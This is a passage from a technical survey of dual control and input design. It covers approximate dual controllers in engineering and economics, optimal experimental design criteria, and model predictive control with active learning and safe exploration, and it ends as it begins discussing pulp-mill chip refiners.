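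Tse and colleagues considered the freedom to choose the nominal trajectory an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on the designer. They wrote that an engineer who knows the plant can supply sensible trajectories, but that the method is of no use to someone who knows nothing about the plant. A limit or a realistic penalty on the input would also keep the certainty-equivalence plan reasonable.

### Norman's first-order version

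Economists had reason to want a faster algorithm, because the backward recursion takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, and a large economic model can add many uncertain coefficients to the state. Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, left the parameters out of the state and ignored products of small deviations. The nominal plan and the corrections then share one backward recursion, which the controller solves once for each decision.

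The simplification drops the covariance between the next output and the parameters. In Case I, this raises the first input from 1.33 to about 1.75, closer to the optimum of 1.63. The cruder approximation happened to do better because the covariance term had made the controller too cautious.

Norman tested the method on a ten-period task in which the output had to stay near zero until the last period and then reach a given target. The plant had three unknown coefficients and almost no dynamics. The passive controller accounted for parameter variances but assumed they would not change. Each cost is the average of 100 runs.

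| Final target | Parameters known | Certainty equivalence | Passive, with variances | First-order dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 17.4 | 9.67 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 5.65 | 32.0 | 46.5 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 54 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 |

When the target was zero, the controller never had to make a large, accurate move, so probing did not help. When the target was 1,000, the final move accounted for most of the cost, and the dual controller did fourteen times better than the passive one.

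The result changed when Norman replaced the plant with an integrator that had a true gain of 1 and a constant disturbance, with a final target of 10. Over 300 runs, the average cost was 15.9 for the passive controller and 20.5 for the dual one, a statistically significant difference. Norman found that the dual controller often overvalued probing when the initial gain estimate was close to zero. In one run with an estimate of 0.157, the passive controller applied −0.98, while the dual controller applied −8.1 and drove the output to −8.4. The final cost was 12.4 for the passive controller and 47.7 for the dual one. The integrator keeps such an error until the controller removes it, whereas in the first plant the error had disappeared by the next period. Probing helped again when Norman raised the final target to 1,000, though only 20 runs support that result.

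### Comparisons with the optimum in economics

David Kendrick brought the method of Tse and Bar-Shalom into economics in 1981, according to *Approximating an Infinite Horizon Model in the presence of optimal experimentation* (2023). Other economists solved small problems of the same kind by dynamic programming, which made it possible to compare the approximate control law with the optimum.

Amman and Kendrick used Beck and Wieland's model, which is the integrator with unknown gain, with later costs discounted by 5 per cent per step. The gain estimate was −0.3, with a variance of 0.25. The two control laws almost agreed when the output was more than 2 from its target. Closer to the target, the optimal controller used larger inputs, as Åström's did. Amman and Kendrick could not yet explain the difference.

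Amman and Tucci (2020), in *How Active is Active Learning*, repeated the comparison for a stable plant with a penalty on the input. The difference depended mainly on the gain estimate divided by its standard deviation:

- At a ratio of 2 or more, the two laws were almost identical.
- Between about 0.4 and 1, the approximate controller usually acted less strongly than the optimum.
- Between about 0.1 and 0.2, it applied very large inputs when the output was far from its target.
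- Below 0.1, it pushed in the opposite direction to the optimal controller.

Amman, Kendrick and Tucci (2020), in *Approximating the value function for optimal experimentation*, likewise found small differences when there was little to learn and a more active optimal policy when there was more to learn. The approximation is therefore least reliable at the low ratios where a cautious controller is most likely to turn off. A designer can compute the ratio before each decision and switch to a simpler probing rule when it is very small.

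Amman and Tucci (2022) later extended the method to an infinite-horizon problem with a drifting gain in *The Dual Approch in an Infinite Horizon Model with a Time-Varying Parameter*. They also treat the case in which the gain estimate is already out of date when the decision takes effect, a situation they describe as common in fiscal policy.

### Sensitivity-based controllers and differential dynamic programming

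The Connecticut group's dual controller for helicopter vibration uses an explicit formula instead of a search over trial inputs, which would be slow for a plant with several inputs. It calculates how sensitive the expected future cost is to the next estimates and their covariance, and uses these sensitivities to correct the numerator and denominator of the cautious law.

Another line of work began in 1966, when David Mayne published differential dynamic programming for nonlinear plants without uncertainty. This method also expands the cost to second order around a trajectory and solves a backward recursion, but it then adopts the improved trajectory and repeats until the trajectory stops changing. Mathis (2024), in *Dual iterative linear quadratic Gaussian control for uncertain nonlinear systems*, argues that wide-sense control is functionally the same algorithm for plants with additive noise,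 and that the two groups developed it independently. Mathis had nearly finished a dual version of a modern descendant of Mayne's method before finding the papers from the 1970s.

Mathis classes wide-sense control as explicit, arguing that additive noise should not affect the control law in differential dynamic programming. The uncertainty terms in wide-sense control must therefore have been added deliberately. Under the more usual definition, wide-sense control is implicit, because those terms come from approximating Bellman's equation and the designer sets no weight. Mathis's own controller also handles noise that grows with the state or the input. In simulations, it controlled a biogas digester with seventeen uncertain parameters and an epidemic model with sixteen.

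Klenske and Hennig extended the 1973 algorithm to plants whose equations are unknown functions. They represent the function by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point, or by a small neural network whose weights become part of the enlarged state. The controller can then probe to learn only the weights that matter for its task. But the noise-free plan no longer has a formula, so the controller must find a nominal trajectory for each trial input by numerical optimisation.

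## Designing an identification experiment in advance

Engineers can avoid weighing learning against control at every step by first running a test solely to identify the plant, then designing a controller from the resulting model. They can take as long as they like to compute the test signal beforehand. The theory comes from statistics, where it is called optimal experimental design, though control engineers usually call it input design.

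### Fisher information

The likelihood is the probability density of the data as a function of the unknown parameters θ. The Fisher information matrix M is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the noise. It measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their true values. Its inverse is a lower bound on the covariance matrix of any unbiased estimate.

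When the next output is φᵀθ plus normal noise of variance σ², the definition reduces to

M = (1/σ²) × expected sum of φφᵀ

For the integrator with unit noise, φ is u, so M is the sum of u², which is the amount a test adds to 1/P. For the plant y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t), with a and b both unknown, the entries of M are sums of y², y u and u², so the input affects M both directly and through the outputs it causes.

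A good design can extract far more information from the same number of measurements. Pronzato (2008), in *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*, gives the example of weighing eight objects on a two-pan balance with error variance σ². Weighing each object once on its own gives eight estimates with variance σ². Weighing all eight together, in eight suitable arrangements across the two pans, reduces each variance to σ²/8. Weighing the objects singly would take 64 measurements to reach the same variance.

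### Comparing information matrices

With several parameters, one test may be better for some of them and worse for others, so the designer needs a single number to rank the tests. The three usual criteria are:

- **D-optimality:** maximise det M, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the estimates.
- **A-optimality:** minimise trace(M⁻¹), the sum of the variances.
- **E-optimality:** maximise the smallest eigenvalue of M, which shortens the longest axis of the ellipsoid.

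The criteria can disagree. In the table, M is diagonal, so each entry is the information about one of two parameters.

| Test | Information | det M | trace(M⁻¹) | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 400 and 2 | 800 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Y | 100 and 6 | 600 | 0.18 | 6 |
| Z | 10 and 10 | 100 | 0.20 | 10 |

Test X is best by the D criterion, Y by the A criterion and Z by the E criterion. Changing the units multiplies every determinant by the same factor, so only the D ranking is sure to stay the same. A weighted A criterion, trace(W M⁻¹), lets the designer give more weight to the parameters that matter for the task.

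Roboticists still use these criteria. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) reports that two recent robot exploration methods, SPI-ACTIVE and ASID, minimise trace(M⁻¹). The paper's own method scores each parameter by how well the data separate it from the others, because the total can be good even when the test has barely identified one parameter.

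### Designing the spectrum

Searching directly for the best input sequence is difficult because information depends on the square of the input. For the integrator, u = 1 and u = −1 each give one unit of information, but u = 0, halfway between them, gives none. A search that moves gradually from one sequence to a better one can therefore get stuck.

The difficulty disappears if the designer chooses the input's power spectrum Φ(ω), which describes how much of its mean square lies at each frequency ω. In a long test of N steps without feedback, each frequency makes its own contribution:

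M = N [M₀ + ∫ m(ω) Φ(ω) dω]

Here m(ω) is the information per unit of power at frequency ω, and M₀ is the information that the noise alone provides. M is linear in Φ, the logarithm of det M is a concave function of M, and a limit on total power is a linear constraint. The problem is therefore convex, so any local optimum is global. The A and E criteria also lead to convex problems. The engineer then generates a signal with the chosen spectrum, for example by filtering white noise.

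Gevers and Bombois (2006), in *Input design*, credit Mehra with showing in 1974 that a finite sum of sinusoids can always achieve the optimum. For the plant with a = 0.9, b = 1 and unit noise, a single sinusoid is enough. With a mean-square input of 1, the D-optimal frequency satisfies

cos ω = 2a/(1 + a²)

which corresponds to a period of about 60 steps. The determinant of the information per step is then 33, compared with 10.5 for white noise of the same power.

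An input's spectrum limits its average power but not its peak amplitude. *Experiment design for impulse response identification with signal matrix models* (2020) optimised the input sequence itself, once under an energy limit and once under an amplitude limit. Neither optimised input looked like the random or pseudo-random signals that engineers normally use.

Optimal tests can also cover too few conditions to check the model. In one of Pronzato's examples, the D-optimal plan for a drug model with four parameters takes eight blood samples at only four different times. It estimates the parameters much more precisely than a conventional schedule, but samples from four times cannot show whether the model is wrong. The single sinusoid has the same weakness, since it reveals little about the plant at other frequencies.

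### One large pulse or many small ones

In the running example, P starts at 1. Reducing it to 0.01 means raising 1/P from 1 to 100, so the squared inputs must add up to 99. Without drift, the order and signs of the inputs make no difference.

| Largest allowed input | Shortest test |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 step, at 9.95 |
| 2 | 25 steps |
| 1 | 99 steps |
| 0.1 | 9,900 steps |

If the gain is 1, the single pulse moves the output by ten standard deviations of the noise. Two opposite pulses of 7.04 give the same information, and the second brings the output back. Alternating between +1 and −1 for 99 steps limits the displacement to 1. Without noise, the squared displacements add up to about 50 in both the two-pulse test and the alternating test, so the smaller pulses reduce the peak displacement but not the sum of squares.

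A long test without feedback also lets noise accumulate in the integrator. Over 99 steps, this noise adds 4,950 to the expected sum of y², whereas under good control it would add about 99. In the two-pulse test, it adds only 3. A long test on an integrator therefore needs a feedback controller running alongside the test signal.

Drift is another reason to keep the test short. If the gain drifts with q = 0.001, inputs of size 1 never bring P below about 0.03, however long the test lasts.

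The figure of 99 assumes independent noise, which averages out. Peregudin and Dinh (2026), in *Exact Noise Limits for Bounded Scalar Stabilization Experiments*, assume only that the disturbance has a root-mean-square size of at most ε. For an integrator with inputs no larger than U, they prove that no experiment planned in advance, however long, can guarantee a stabilising controller if ε is |b|U/2 or more, because the disturbance could cancel half the effect of every input. The data would then fit a gain of b and a gain of zero equally well, and no controller can stabilise an integrator with zero gain. With b = 0.1 and U = 1, the limit is only 0.05.

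For an unstable plant, a longer test can be worse. With a = 2, a single input can rule out a zero gain for any ε below 0.5|b|U, but every sufficiently long test fails to do so once ε exceeds 0.39|b|U.

### When the best test depends on the answer

The formula for the best frequency contains a, which the test is supposed to measure. If a is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the best period is about 10 steps instead of 60. *The explicit constraint force method for optimal experimental design* (2026) describes the general dilemma that a truly optimal design requires knowing the system's response in advance, which would make the experiment unnecessary.

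The next table shows the consequences of a wrong guess. All signals have the same power, and each entry is the determinant of the information matrix per step.

| Test signal | If a = 0.9 | If a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of 60 steps | 33.0 | 1.5 |
| Period of 10 steps | 7.9 | 3.1 |
| Both, with half the power each | 26.7 | 2.7 |
| White noise | 10.5 | 2.7 |

A signal designed for the wrong value does worse than white noise, while the combined signal does fairly well in both cases.

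In sequential design, a first test with an ordinary signal gives parameter estimates, which are used to design the next test. *Adaptive experiment design for LTI systems* (2013) describes a continuous version, which recalculates the spectrum as the estimates change. In the simulations of *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification* (2026), an initial phase of 850 steps provides the first estimate. Pronzato points out that sequential design is a form of certainty equivalence, because each new test is designed as if the latest estimate were correct. Choosing early tests so that later ones will be better designed is another dual control problem, but the gains from solving it seem marginal.

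Bayesian design averages the criterion over a prior distribution. If the two values of a are equally likely, the combined signal has the highest average log-determinant of the four. *A case study in ensemble optimal control for Bayesian input design* (2025) explains that averaging takes more computation because the designer has to predict the experiment for many parameter values at once. A fully Bayesian alternative maximises the expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty from prior to posterior. *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) notes that this criterion still works when the data cannot identify every parameter, whereas many Fisher-based criteria need an invertible M.

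Worst-case design maximises the lowest value of the criterion. Here it selects the 10-step signal, since no signal can exceed 3.1 when a = 0.5, but that signal is a poor choice if a = 0.9. If the designer instead compares each value with the best attainable for the same a, the combined signal is the best of the four, reaching at least 81 per cent of the attainable value in both cases.

### From accurate parameters to adequate control

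In the 1970s, researchers mostly tried to estimate the parameters as accurately as possible for a given input power. In the mid-1980s, Lennart Ljung and others derived formulas for the error in a plant's estimated frequency response, which allowed them to design experiments for a particular use of the model. The formulas assumed models of very high order, and Gevers and Bombois report that the results could be misleading for models of ordinary order.

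The next change came in *Least costly identification experiment for control* (2006), where Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues fixed the required control performance and looked for the cheapest test that would achieve it, rather than for the most accurate model. Cost matters because the test disturbs production and because model development takes 75 per cent of the budget of an advanced control project, by an estimate that Gevers and Bombois quote.

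*Applications Oriented Input Design in Time-Domain Through Cyclic Methods* (2014) sets out the problem in a general form. The designer first defines the set of models that would give acceptable control, then minimises the test's power, energy or duration. The test must still be informative enough for the confidence ellipsoid to fit inside this set.

The integrator shows why this differs from asking for a small P. Suppose we allow certainty equivalence to raise the output variance at most 1 per cent above its minimum. The estimate must then be within about 10 per cent of b. For 95 per cent confidence, its standard deviation must be about 0.051|b|, so the squared inputs must add up to about 384/b², which is 384 for a gain of 1 and 38,400 for a gain of 0.1. The earlier test, whose squared inputs added up to 99, would leave the estimate of the smaller gain with a standard deviation as large as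 the gain itself.

When a model has several parameters, most of the saving comes from leaving the unimportant ones uncertain. Larsson, Annergren and Hjalmarsson (2011), in *On Optimal Input Design in System Identification for Model Predictive Control*, measured this saving in simulations of four connected water tanks. Two pumps fed the tanks, and the controller had to make the levels in the lower two follow a reference. It used model predictive control, which plans inputs over a short horizon, applies the first and plans again. The researchers first estimated the parameters from a white-noise test. They then simulated how errors in each parameter would affect control, and computed the lowest-power input that should, with 95 per cent probability, give a model with a performance loss of at most 1 per cent.

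The optimal input had most of its power at low frequencies, where the tanks' response shows how far a sustained pump voltage eventually moves the water levels. In 100 simulated experiments, this input gave acceptable models 91 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for white noise of the same power. White noise needed eight times as many samples to match the optimal input. The optimal input fell short of 95 per cent partly because a linear model was fitted to nonlinear tanks, since its figure rose to 94 per cent when the simulated plant was linear.

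Larsson and colleagues also compared a strong test of 100 samples with a weak one of 10,000 samples and the same total energy, this time allowing a loss of only 0.01 per cent. The weak test gave acceptable models in 85 per cent of cases and the strong test in none of them, because large inputs drove the tanks too far from the levels at which the linear model was accurate. The sum of squared inputs is therefore a sufficient guide only while the plant stays close to linear.

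*Without tailored modeling data, no satisfactory control*, a 2015 talk by Bombois, goes beyond simulation by showing 20 trials on a laboratory tank rig. The optimal signal always led to adequate control, while white noise of equal power gave more variable results. A study on a grid simulator found that a ten-minute test could measure the damping of oscillations in an electricity network carrying 40,000 MW with an injection of only 6 MVA.

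Such tests remain difficult to combine with limits on the plant. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) lists as an open question how to design informative inputs while ensuring that the learned model has the properties the controller needs, especially when data are scarce.

### Testing first or learning during control

A separate test is most useful when the parameters are constant and normal operation provides little information about them. It also removes the usual starting conditions for turn-off, because the cautious controller then begins with P small compared with b̂².

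A large test can be wasteful if normal operation is informative. For the integrator with a constant gain and 10,000 steps to go, a test made of pairs of opposite pulses adds about S/2 to the sum of y², where S is the sum of (b u)² during the test. A certainty-equivalence controller that does not update its estimate after the test loses about 1/S per step, so the total loss, S/2 + 10,000/S, has a minimum of about 141 at S = 141. But if the controller keeps updating a reasonably good estimate, its ordinary corrections for noise add about 1 to S at every step. The loss at step t is then roughly 1/t, which adds up to about 9 over the whole task.

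*Optimal exploration strategies for finite horizon regret minimization in some adaptive control* (2022) finds the same contrast in an approximate model of the problem. If normal operation identifies all the parameters, the extra loss from not knowing them need only grow with the logarithm of the task's length, and adding no test signal is often best. If normal operation doesn't identify them all, the loss grows with the square root of the length, and the best test signal comes entirely at the start. Many earlier methods instead spread the signal over the task with decreasing power.

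An early test can soon make up for the loss it causes. *Regret Minimization in Scalar, Static, Non-linear Optimization Problems* (2024) reports 1,000 simulations of a 50-step task. The average extra loss was 10.7 with no test signal and 9.4 with a random one at the start, and the early test had made up for its initial loss after about half the task. A binary signal did better than a Gaussian one, perhaps because the binary signal's energy is the same in every run.

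The length of the test matters too. Iannelli, Khosravi and Smith (2019), in *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem*, simulated two stable plants over 100 steps, with random inputs first and control afterwards. The best time to switch depended on the unknown plant. This scheme also makes no use of the information that control itself could provide, so they proposed a single controller that combines feedback with a test signal whose strength varies over time.

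Drift weakens the case for a single test. With q = 0.02, the gain variance rises from 0.01 back to 1 in 50 steps without excitation, so the engineer would have to repeat the test continually. With q = 0.0001, the same loss of accuracy takes 9,900 steps, and an occasional test may be enough. If every test requires a shutdown, the fixed cost of shutting down favours either fewer, larger tests or a weak test signal during production. In *Least disturbing closed-loop identification experiment for control*, Bombois, Scorletti and Van den Hof designed tests that use such a signal while the existing controller keeps running.

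Keeping a controller in the loop also makes the test safer, provided the engineer already knows enough to choose one that works. In *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling*, Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2020) use an initial data set to find a feedback law that, at a chosen confidence level, stabilises every plant consistent with the data. During the test, they add random excitation to this feedback. They make the final controller a function of the estimates the test will produce, which lets them bound its performance before the test begins. The bound relies on an approximation of how much information the test will yield, and the initial data must contain some information about every parameter. An engineer who does not yet know the sign of the gain may have no such feedback law.

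## Building probing into model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, so it could in principle compare a probe's drawbacks with its later benefit while the plant keeps running. Like the water-tank controller, it applies only the first planned input before planning again, and every plan must stay within the limits on inputs and outputs. If the plant's parameters are uncertain, an estimator can update their estimated values between plans, so the controller adapts but learns only passively.

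### Why an ordinary plan contains no probing

In the running example (y = 1, b̂ = 0.1, P = 1), a certainty-equivalence controller with a five-step horizon sets the gain to 0.1 throughout the plan. Without input limits, the best plan is −10 followed by four zeros. A more careful controller treats the gain as one unknown constant with variance P. If U is the sum of the first k inputs, the expected squared output after k steps is

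(y + b̂U)² + P U² + k

This is lowest at U = −0.099 for every k, so the best plan is the cautious input followed by zeros, even with a longer horizon.

The estimator will revise b̂ and P after the next measurement, but neither plan accounts for this, so an input scores no better for halving P.

Input limits can hide the problem. If the input cannot exceed 1 in magnitude, the certainty-equivalence controller plans −1 at all five steps, and the first lowers P to 0.5. This learning is accidental and fades as the output approaches the target.

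### Predicting the effect of a plan on the estimates

For active learning, the planner needs to predict how its inputs will change the variance. It can do this by applying the update P/(1 + P u²) for each planned input in turn.

This makes the optimisation non-convex, whereas ordinary MPC with a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits is convex. Positive and negative inputs both lower the variance, so the cost can have two minima, as it did with the variance penalty.

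Predicting the variance is not enough, because a better estimate helps only if the controller can respond to it. If the plan fixes every input now, the expected squared output depends only on the current P, by the formula above. Many designs avoid this difficulty by assuming that each future measurement will equal its predicted value. They include the fall in uncertainty but ignore the corresponding change in the estimate, as though later feedback would cancel it without increasing the expected squared output.

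That assumption can work well when the plant's state is uncertain, but it works badly for the unknown gain. With two steps left in the running example, it gives a first input of −0.20, the same to two decimals as if P stayed at 1. The benefit of the measurement comes mostly from the chance that it will move the estimate well away from 0.1, since becoming slightly surer that the gain is 0.1 saves almost nothing.

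A scenario tree includes that chance. The planner considers several possible values of each future measurement, updates the belief for each one, and chooses a separate later input for each branch. The table compares the resulting first inputs when two steps are left. The tree uses the three-valued noise from the earlier Bellman calculation.

| Treatment of the next measurement | First input |
|---|---|
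| Ignored | −0.10 |
| Set to its predicted value | −0.20 |
| Three possible values | −0.60 |
| All possible values | −0.51 |

The tree grows quickly. With three branches at every measurement, a ten-step plan contains 29,524 inputs. Branching only at the first two measurements reduces this to 76, but the planner then ignores anything it could learn later.

### Requiring excitation

Another option is to keep the ordinary cost and require the inputs to be informative. *Auto-Optimization with Active Learning in Uncertain Environment* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites early work by Genceli and Nikolaou (1996) and notes that methods of this kind often had difficulty guaranteeing stability or convergence. Later designs for linear plants put a measure of excitation in the cost and a linearised excitation condition in the constraints. In 2018, Mesbah published a survey of work combining MPC with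 dual control.

For a single unknown gain, the constraint could require the squared inputs in the plan to add up to at least 1. This is non-convex too, since it excludes the region around zero. It may also fail to produce any excitation. If inputs are penalized, the optimal plan often puts a single large test input at the end, where no later input has to undo its effect. The controller applies only the first input and then plans again, so it can postpone the test indefinitely. Counting inputs already applied in a moving window prevents this, because the present input eventually has to meet the requirement.

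Tan and colleagues use a different safeguard, in which the planner adds a random test signal at the end of the horizon and checks whether each new plan is informative. If it is not, the controller reuses the previous plan, shifted by one step, which brings the test signal closer to being applied. The optimisation contains no excitation constraint, which avoids that source of non-convexity, but the check is weak because any excitation above zero passes.

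### Searching for an unknown operating point

In Tan and colleagues' problem, the plant is known but the best operating point is not. A solar panel, for instance, delivers the most power at a voltage that changes with sunlight and temperature. The expected cost has one term for the distance from the estimated best point and another for the uncertainty about where that point is. Their ordinary controller treats the uncertainty term as a constant and drops it. Their active controller predicts how planned outputs will narrow the set of possible parameters, so both terms depend on the inputs.

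In a numerical example, the reward was −1 + 2y − y², which is highest at y = 1, and the measurement noise could be as large as 1. The active controller narrowed the parameter set and converged on the best output faster than the ordinary one. It also did better in simulations of a solar panel and a small drone looking for a light source.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control*, treat the same kind of problem with a plan of only one step. They call the method dual control for exploration and exploitation. Several estimators each predict the best operating point, and the cost is

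(distance from their average)² + (spread among their predictions)

The designer does not have to choose a weight for the second term, but the term does not strictly follow from minimising the expected one-step error. The next measurement arrives too late to improve the next output, so the exact expected error would contain no term that rewards probing. The term appears because the controller replaces the measurement with a prediction of it. In effect, the term substitutes for the benefit of probing at later steps, which the plan leaves out.

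The test case was an electric car whose controller had to find the cruising speed that best balances energy use against travel time, a speed that changes with wind and load. The new solver linearises the errors inside the squares, solves the resulting least-squares problem, and repeats this a few times. In simulation, the total reward lost by driving at the wrong speed was 0.47, compared with 2.99 for an earlier version that followed the gradient of the same cost function. On a vehicle processor connected to a simulated car, each decision took at most 83 microseconds. All the methods compared explored in some way, so the results show that the new solver is better but do not measure the value of exploration.

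### Planning over beliefs

Belief-space MPC plans the state estimate and its covariance together, which suits plants whose input affects measurement quality. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of measuring a current through the heat it produces. The heat is proportional to the current times the applied voltage, so at zero voltage the measurement carries no information about the current. The paper calls such measurements bilinear because they contain the product of the state and the input.

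Choi, Dean and Sattar (2026), in *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations*, tested belief-space MPC on two simulated plants with known coefficients. In one, the sensors multiplied a state by roughly 0.01 + 3u. If a single state and the measurement noise both have variance 1, a measurement at u = 0 leaves the state's variance almost unchanged, while one at u = 0.5 lowers it to 0.30.

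The baseline was certainty-equivalence control of the estimated state, also called separation-based control. In these simulations its inputs stayed close to zero, so it got little information about the plant. If the sensor needed an input to work at all and the estimate started at zero, this controller would never apply an input. The result closely resembles turn-off, though the controller is not cautious.

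Choi and colleagues instead minimised a cost that included the predicted covariance of the state. The table gives average costs over ten runs of 300 steps.

| Plant | Controller | State cost | Input cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random coefficients | Separation-based | 124.7 | 2.4 | 127.1 |
| Random coefficients | Belief-space | 87.1 | 18.6 | 105.6 |
| Three double integrators | Separation-based | 876.2 | 53.9 | 930.2 |
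| Three double integrators | Belief-space | 422.6 | 146.3 | 568.9 |

Total cost fell by 16.9 and 38.8 per cent. An MPC version of the separation-based controller did no better than the original, so the improvement did not come from repeated planning alone. The advantage shrank when the sensor worked well without an input, when inputs were heavily penalized, or when the plant was more stable.

Because the problem was non-convex, the result could depend on where the search started. On the double integrators, starting from the separation-based plan sometimes led to much higher costs than starting from a random plan, probably because the separation-based plan was so close to zero.

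The two MPC controllers disagreed more as the covariance grew. Wang and colleagues mention other recent work that measures dual behaviour by the input's dependence on the covariance. This measure needs care when the gain is unknown, because the input of a merely cautious controller also depends on the covariance.

For some plants with bilinear observations, the loss from not probing grows with the length of the task. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) compares controllers with the best plan that fixes every input in advance. When information strength is in an intermediate range, the advantage of occasional probing over this plan grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the advantage of certainty equivalence stays bounded. The theorem concerns certainty-equivalent feedback in general,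 so it does not measure the loss of any particular MPC design.

### How limits produce caution

With limits on the output, a controller can become cautious even if its cost ignores P. Suppose that the integrator's next output must stay below 3 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Its standard deviation is √(1 + P u²), so the predicted output must satisfy

y + b̂u ≤ 3 − 1.645 √(1 + P u²)

Engineers call the safety margin on the right the back-off. In the running example, the certainty-equivalence input of −10 would need a margin of 16.5, and the strongest negative input that meets the condition is −0.77. Once P has fallen to 0.01, the margin at −10 is only 2.3, and the controller may apply the full input. Learning therefore also lets the plant operate closer to its limits.

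Tube MPC plans for the worst case instead of using a probability. It plans a central path and surrounds it with a tube that contains the true path for every parameter value and disturbance in specified sets. The whole tube must stay within the limits. A large parameter set makes the tube wide, which may force a robot to slow down or take a longer route.

### Exploring within safety limits and a budget

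Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, use tube MPC to decide when a robot may explore. At each planning time, the method works as follows:

1. It computes a backup path to the goal that is safe for every parameter value still possible.
2. It generates informative detours of different lengths, each of which returns to the backup path.
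3. It builds a tube around each detour and rejects those that could break a limit.
4. It rejects detours that would take the total planned cost over the budget.
5. It chooses the remaining detour with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, with a discount for length. If none remains, the robot follows the backup path.

Before the robot moves, the method can bound how much the uncertainty will fall. If the integrator's noise never exceeded 1 in size, two gains could both be consistent with the same output change only if they differed by at most 2/|u|. An input of u = 4 would therefore confine the gain to an interval no wider than 0.5.

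In a simulated quadrotor flight with unknown air drag, the method narrowed the drag interval by 88 per cent and reduced the mission cost to 82.5 per cent of a robust planner's cost without learning. A second flight had two unknown drag coefficients and passed through a narrow corridor. Its cost was 81.3 per cent of the robust planner's, but many detours in the corridor failed the safety check, and one of the two drag intervals shrank by only 34 per cent.

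The 2025 comparison did not separate active from passive learning. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) added a passive controller and one with an information term in its cost function. It also added a simulated racing car with unknown tyre friction.

| Method | Quadrotor arrival on three courses (s) | Racing lap (s) |
|---|---|---|
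| No learning | 18.7, 16.0, 15.9 | 244.9 |
| Passive learning | 10.8, 11.8, 11.7 | 77.1 |
| Information term in the cost | 14.0, 12.0, 11.9 | 77.9 |
| Gatekeeper | 10.0, 11.6, 11.5 | 76.4 |

Passive learning provided nearly all of the improvement. Ordinary racing already provides a lot of information about tyre friction, so deliberate exploration added little. Exploration's largest benefit over passive learning was about 8 per cent, on the first quadrotor course.

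The car was slower with the information term than with passive learning. The controller with that term spent 71 seconds of its lap on informative driving, compared with 10.5 seconds for the gatekeeper. It continued this driving after the friction estimate was good enough. The gatekeeper used 0.66 of its racing budget of 8, so the budget did not restrict it in this test.

### Benefits beyond the horizon

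Information has value in a plan only if the horizon is long enough for the controller to use it. If an input takes d steps to affect the output, the controller receives the information after d steps, and its response appears in the output after another d. The horizon must therefore be at least 2d steps, which is two for the integrator and six for a plant with a three-step delay.

A planner can undervalue information even when its horizon is long enough for it to probe. In the running example, the optimal first input is −0.51 with two steps left and about −1.4 with many. An exact planner that always looked two steps ahead would therefore probe too weakly in a long task. Near the end of the task it would probe too strongly, unless the designer shortened the horizon, because it would include the value of using the information after the task had ended.

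A terminal cost can represent the steps beyond the horizon. The usual terminal cost depends only on the final state, so a smaller P at the end of the plan does not lower it. Adding a term that rises with P would help, but the designer must then estimate the long-run value of information, which is the quantity that makes dual control difficult. Choi and colleagues include the final state covariance in their terminal cost. Their controller outperformed the separation-based one at every horizon they tried, from 5 to 30 steps.

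### Guarantees for safety, stability and learning

The standard stability proof for MPC takes the previous plan, removes the input already applied and adds a safe input at the end. The shifted plan is feasible and has a lower cost, so the optimal cost falls at every step. Learning undermines this argument because each measurement changes the estimates on which the cost depends. A probe may also deliberately drive the plant away from its target.

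| Design | Limits | Stability or convergence | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | None in the problem | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Tan and colleagues | If the first plan is feasible, later ones are too | Output converges to the best point if excitation persists | Parameter set shrinks to the true value if excitation persists |
| Naveed and colleagues, tube version | The robot stays within them for all parameters and disturbances in the specified sets | Backup tube ends in the goal region | True value stays in the set, which need not shrink |
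| Dong and colleagues | None in the problem | Local convergence of the solver only | No guarantee |

The tube guarantee holds only if the state is measured exactly and a feasible backup path exists at every planning time. In the 2025 version, the budget guarantee covers the planned mission cost and assumes that a smaller parameter set never raises the cost of the backup path. In the 2026 version, it covers only the predicted extra cost of exploring, so the actual cost may be higher.

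For the racing car, Naveed and colleagues replaced the tube with 1,000 simulated runs of each candidate manoeuvre. With 95 per cent confidence, every manoeuvre that passes has a failure probability below a chosen tolerance. This guarantee assumes a particular distribution of friction and disturbances and applies to only one planning time, so the risk over a whole lap can be much higher. In a low-friction test, the manoeuvres accepted at tolerances of 5 and 10 per cent both violated the tyre-force limit, while the one accepted at 1 per cent did not.

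Guarantees based on parameter sets also depend on a correct noise bound. The integrator's noise is normally distributed, so it has no upper limit. If a designer set the bound at three standard deviations, the noise would have a 93 per cent chance of exceeding it at least once in 1,000 steps. A single violation would exclude the true gain from the set, and the safety guarantee would no longer cover the real plant.

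## Judging whether a dual controller is worth installing

Most of the evidence for dual control comes from simulations. There are few reports of its use on real equipment, and many of those come from pulp and paper mills, where the gain of some machines changes sign during production.

### Wood-chip refiners

A chip refiner grinds wood into pulp between two grooved plates. Steam and fibres form a thin pad between the plates, and grinding this pad loads the motor. The controller adjusts the gap between the plates to hold the motor load at a set-point, because the energy used per ton strongly affects pulp quality.

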